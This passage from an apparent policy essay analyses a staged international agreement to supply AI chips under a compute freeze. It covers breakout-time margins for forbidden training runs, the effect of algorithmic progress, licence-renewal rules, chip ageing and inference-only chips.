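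The second step is deliberately small. It gives inspectors a year's warning of problems with their equipment while the frozen chips still account for most of the recipient's capacity. In the third step, the recipient gives up its old chips and ends with twice the speed it started with. If the supplier then failed to complete the fourth step, the recipient would have a grievance but be no worse off than before the deal.

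If a forbidden run is defined as one that uses 10^27 FLOP, the schedule leaves enough time for a 30-day response at every step, and for a 90-day response until the fourth step. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve the time available, which would still leave 36 days at the last step.

The figures in brackets are much worse. If algorithms keep improving, a 30-day response comes too late from the second step onwards. By the third year, the largest safe stock would be about 36,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than the frozen stock, which would have to shrink even if nobody built the campus.

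The supplier cannot safely promise 400,000 ordinary chips three years ahead unless something else in the agreement holds. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms, which might slow the decline but would be hard to verify and very unpopular. The parties could instead accept that models trained below the ceiling will become more capable, and give up part of the freeze's purpose. Or the supplier could promise at most 36,000 chips that can train models and make up the rest with chips that cannot. The third option seems the most dependable to measure and enforce, but it requires someone to develop inference chips that are useless for training.

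### Control and delay

A recipient could reasonably object that a campus with foreign licences, foreign inspectors and a list of approved models does not really belong to it. China refused most of the H200s, which came with far fewer conditions. Supporters of the schedule can reply that dependence helped make the promise to North Korea believable, but that reply is weak when the recipient can make its own chips.

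The objection is weaker if the controls apply to both sides. A Chinese campus whose licences needed American approval would be easier to accept if large American data centres needed Chinese approval too. The parties could also choose what happens when they disagree. If licences renew unless two of three governments object, a supplier cannot shut the campus down alone, as it could if they lapsed unless everyone agreed. Renewal by default protects the recipient's hospitals and offices, but it also makes a forbidden training run harder to stop. Alternatively, the recipient could choose between a large campus with tight controls and a much smaller one with few. None of this would satisfy a state that wanted the campus to train frontier models, which the agreement is meant to prevent.

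Delay could also leave the recipient with outdated chips. Scher and colleagues expect an AI chip to be useful for only a few years, so a chip that the parties chose at signing could be near the end of its life when it arrived. Meanwhile, the supplier would have had newer chips to use. The parties can avoid this by promising a total computing speed and a maximum age for the chips, such as 400,000 H100-equivalents from a model released in the previous 18 months. Newer chips would also need less electricity to reach that speed.

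That keeps the hardware current, but the recipient's share of the world's compute would still shrink every year if others kept building. The recipient might ask for a promise that grows with the supplier's capacity. This is a fair request, but it conflicts with the breakout calculation, because the safe number of training-capable chips falls as algorithms improve. The parties could instead index the promise to the amount of inference the campus can provide, measured in answers of an agreed quality, and let the supplier meet it with inference-only chips or better software. The recipient's X-ray clinics and translators would then keep up with those elsewhere, although its AI developers would not.
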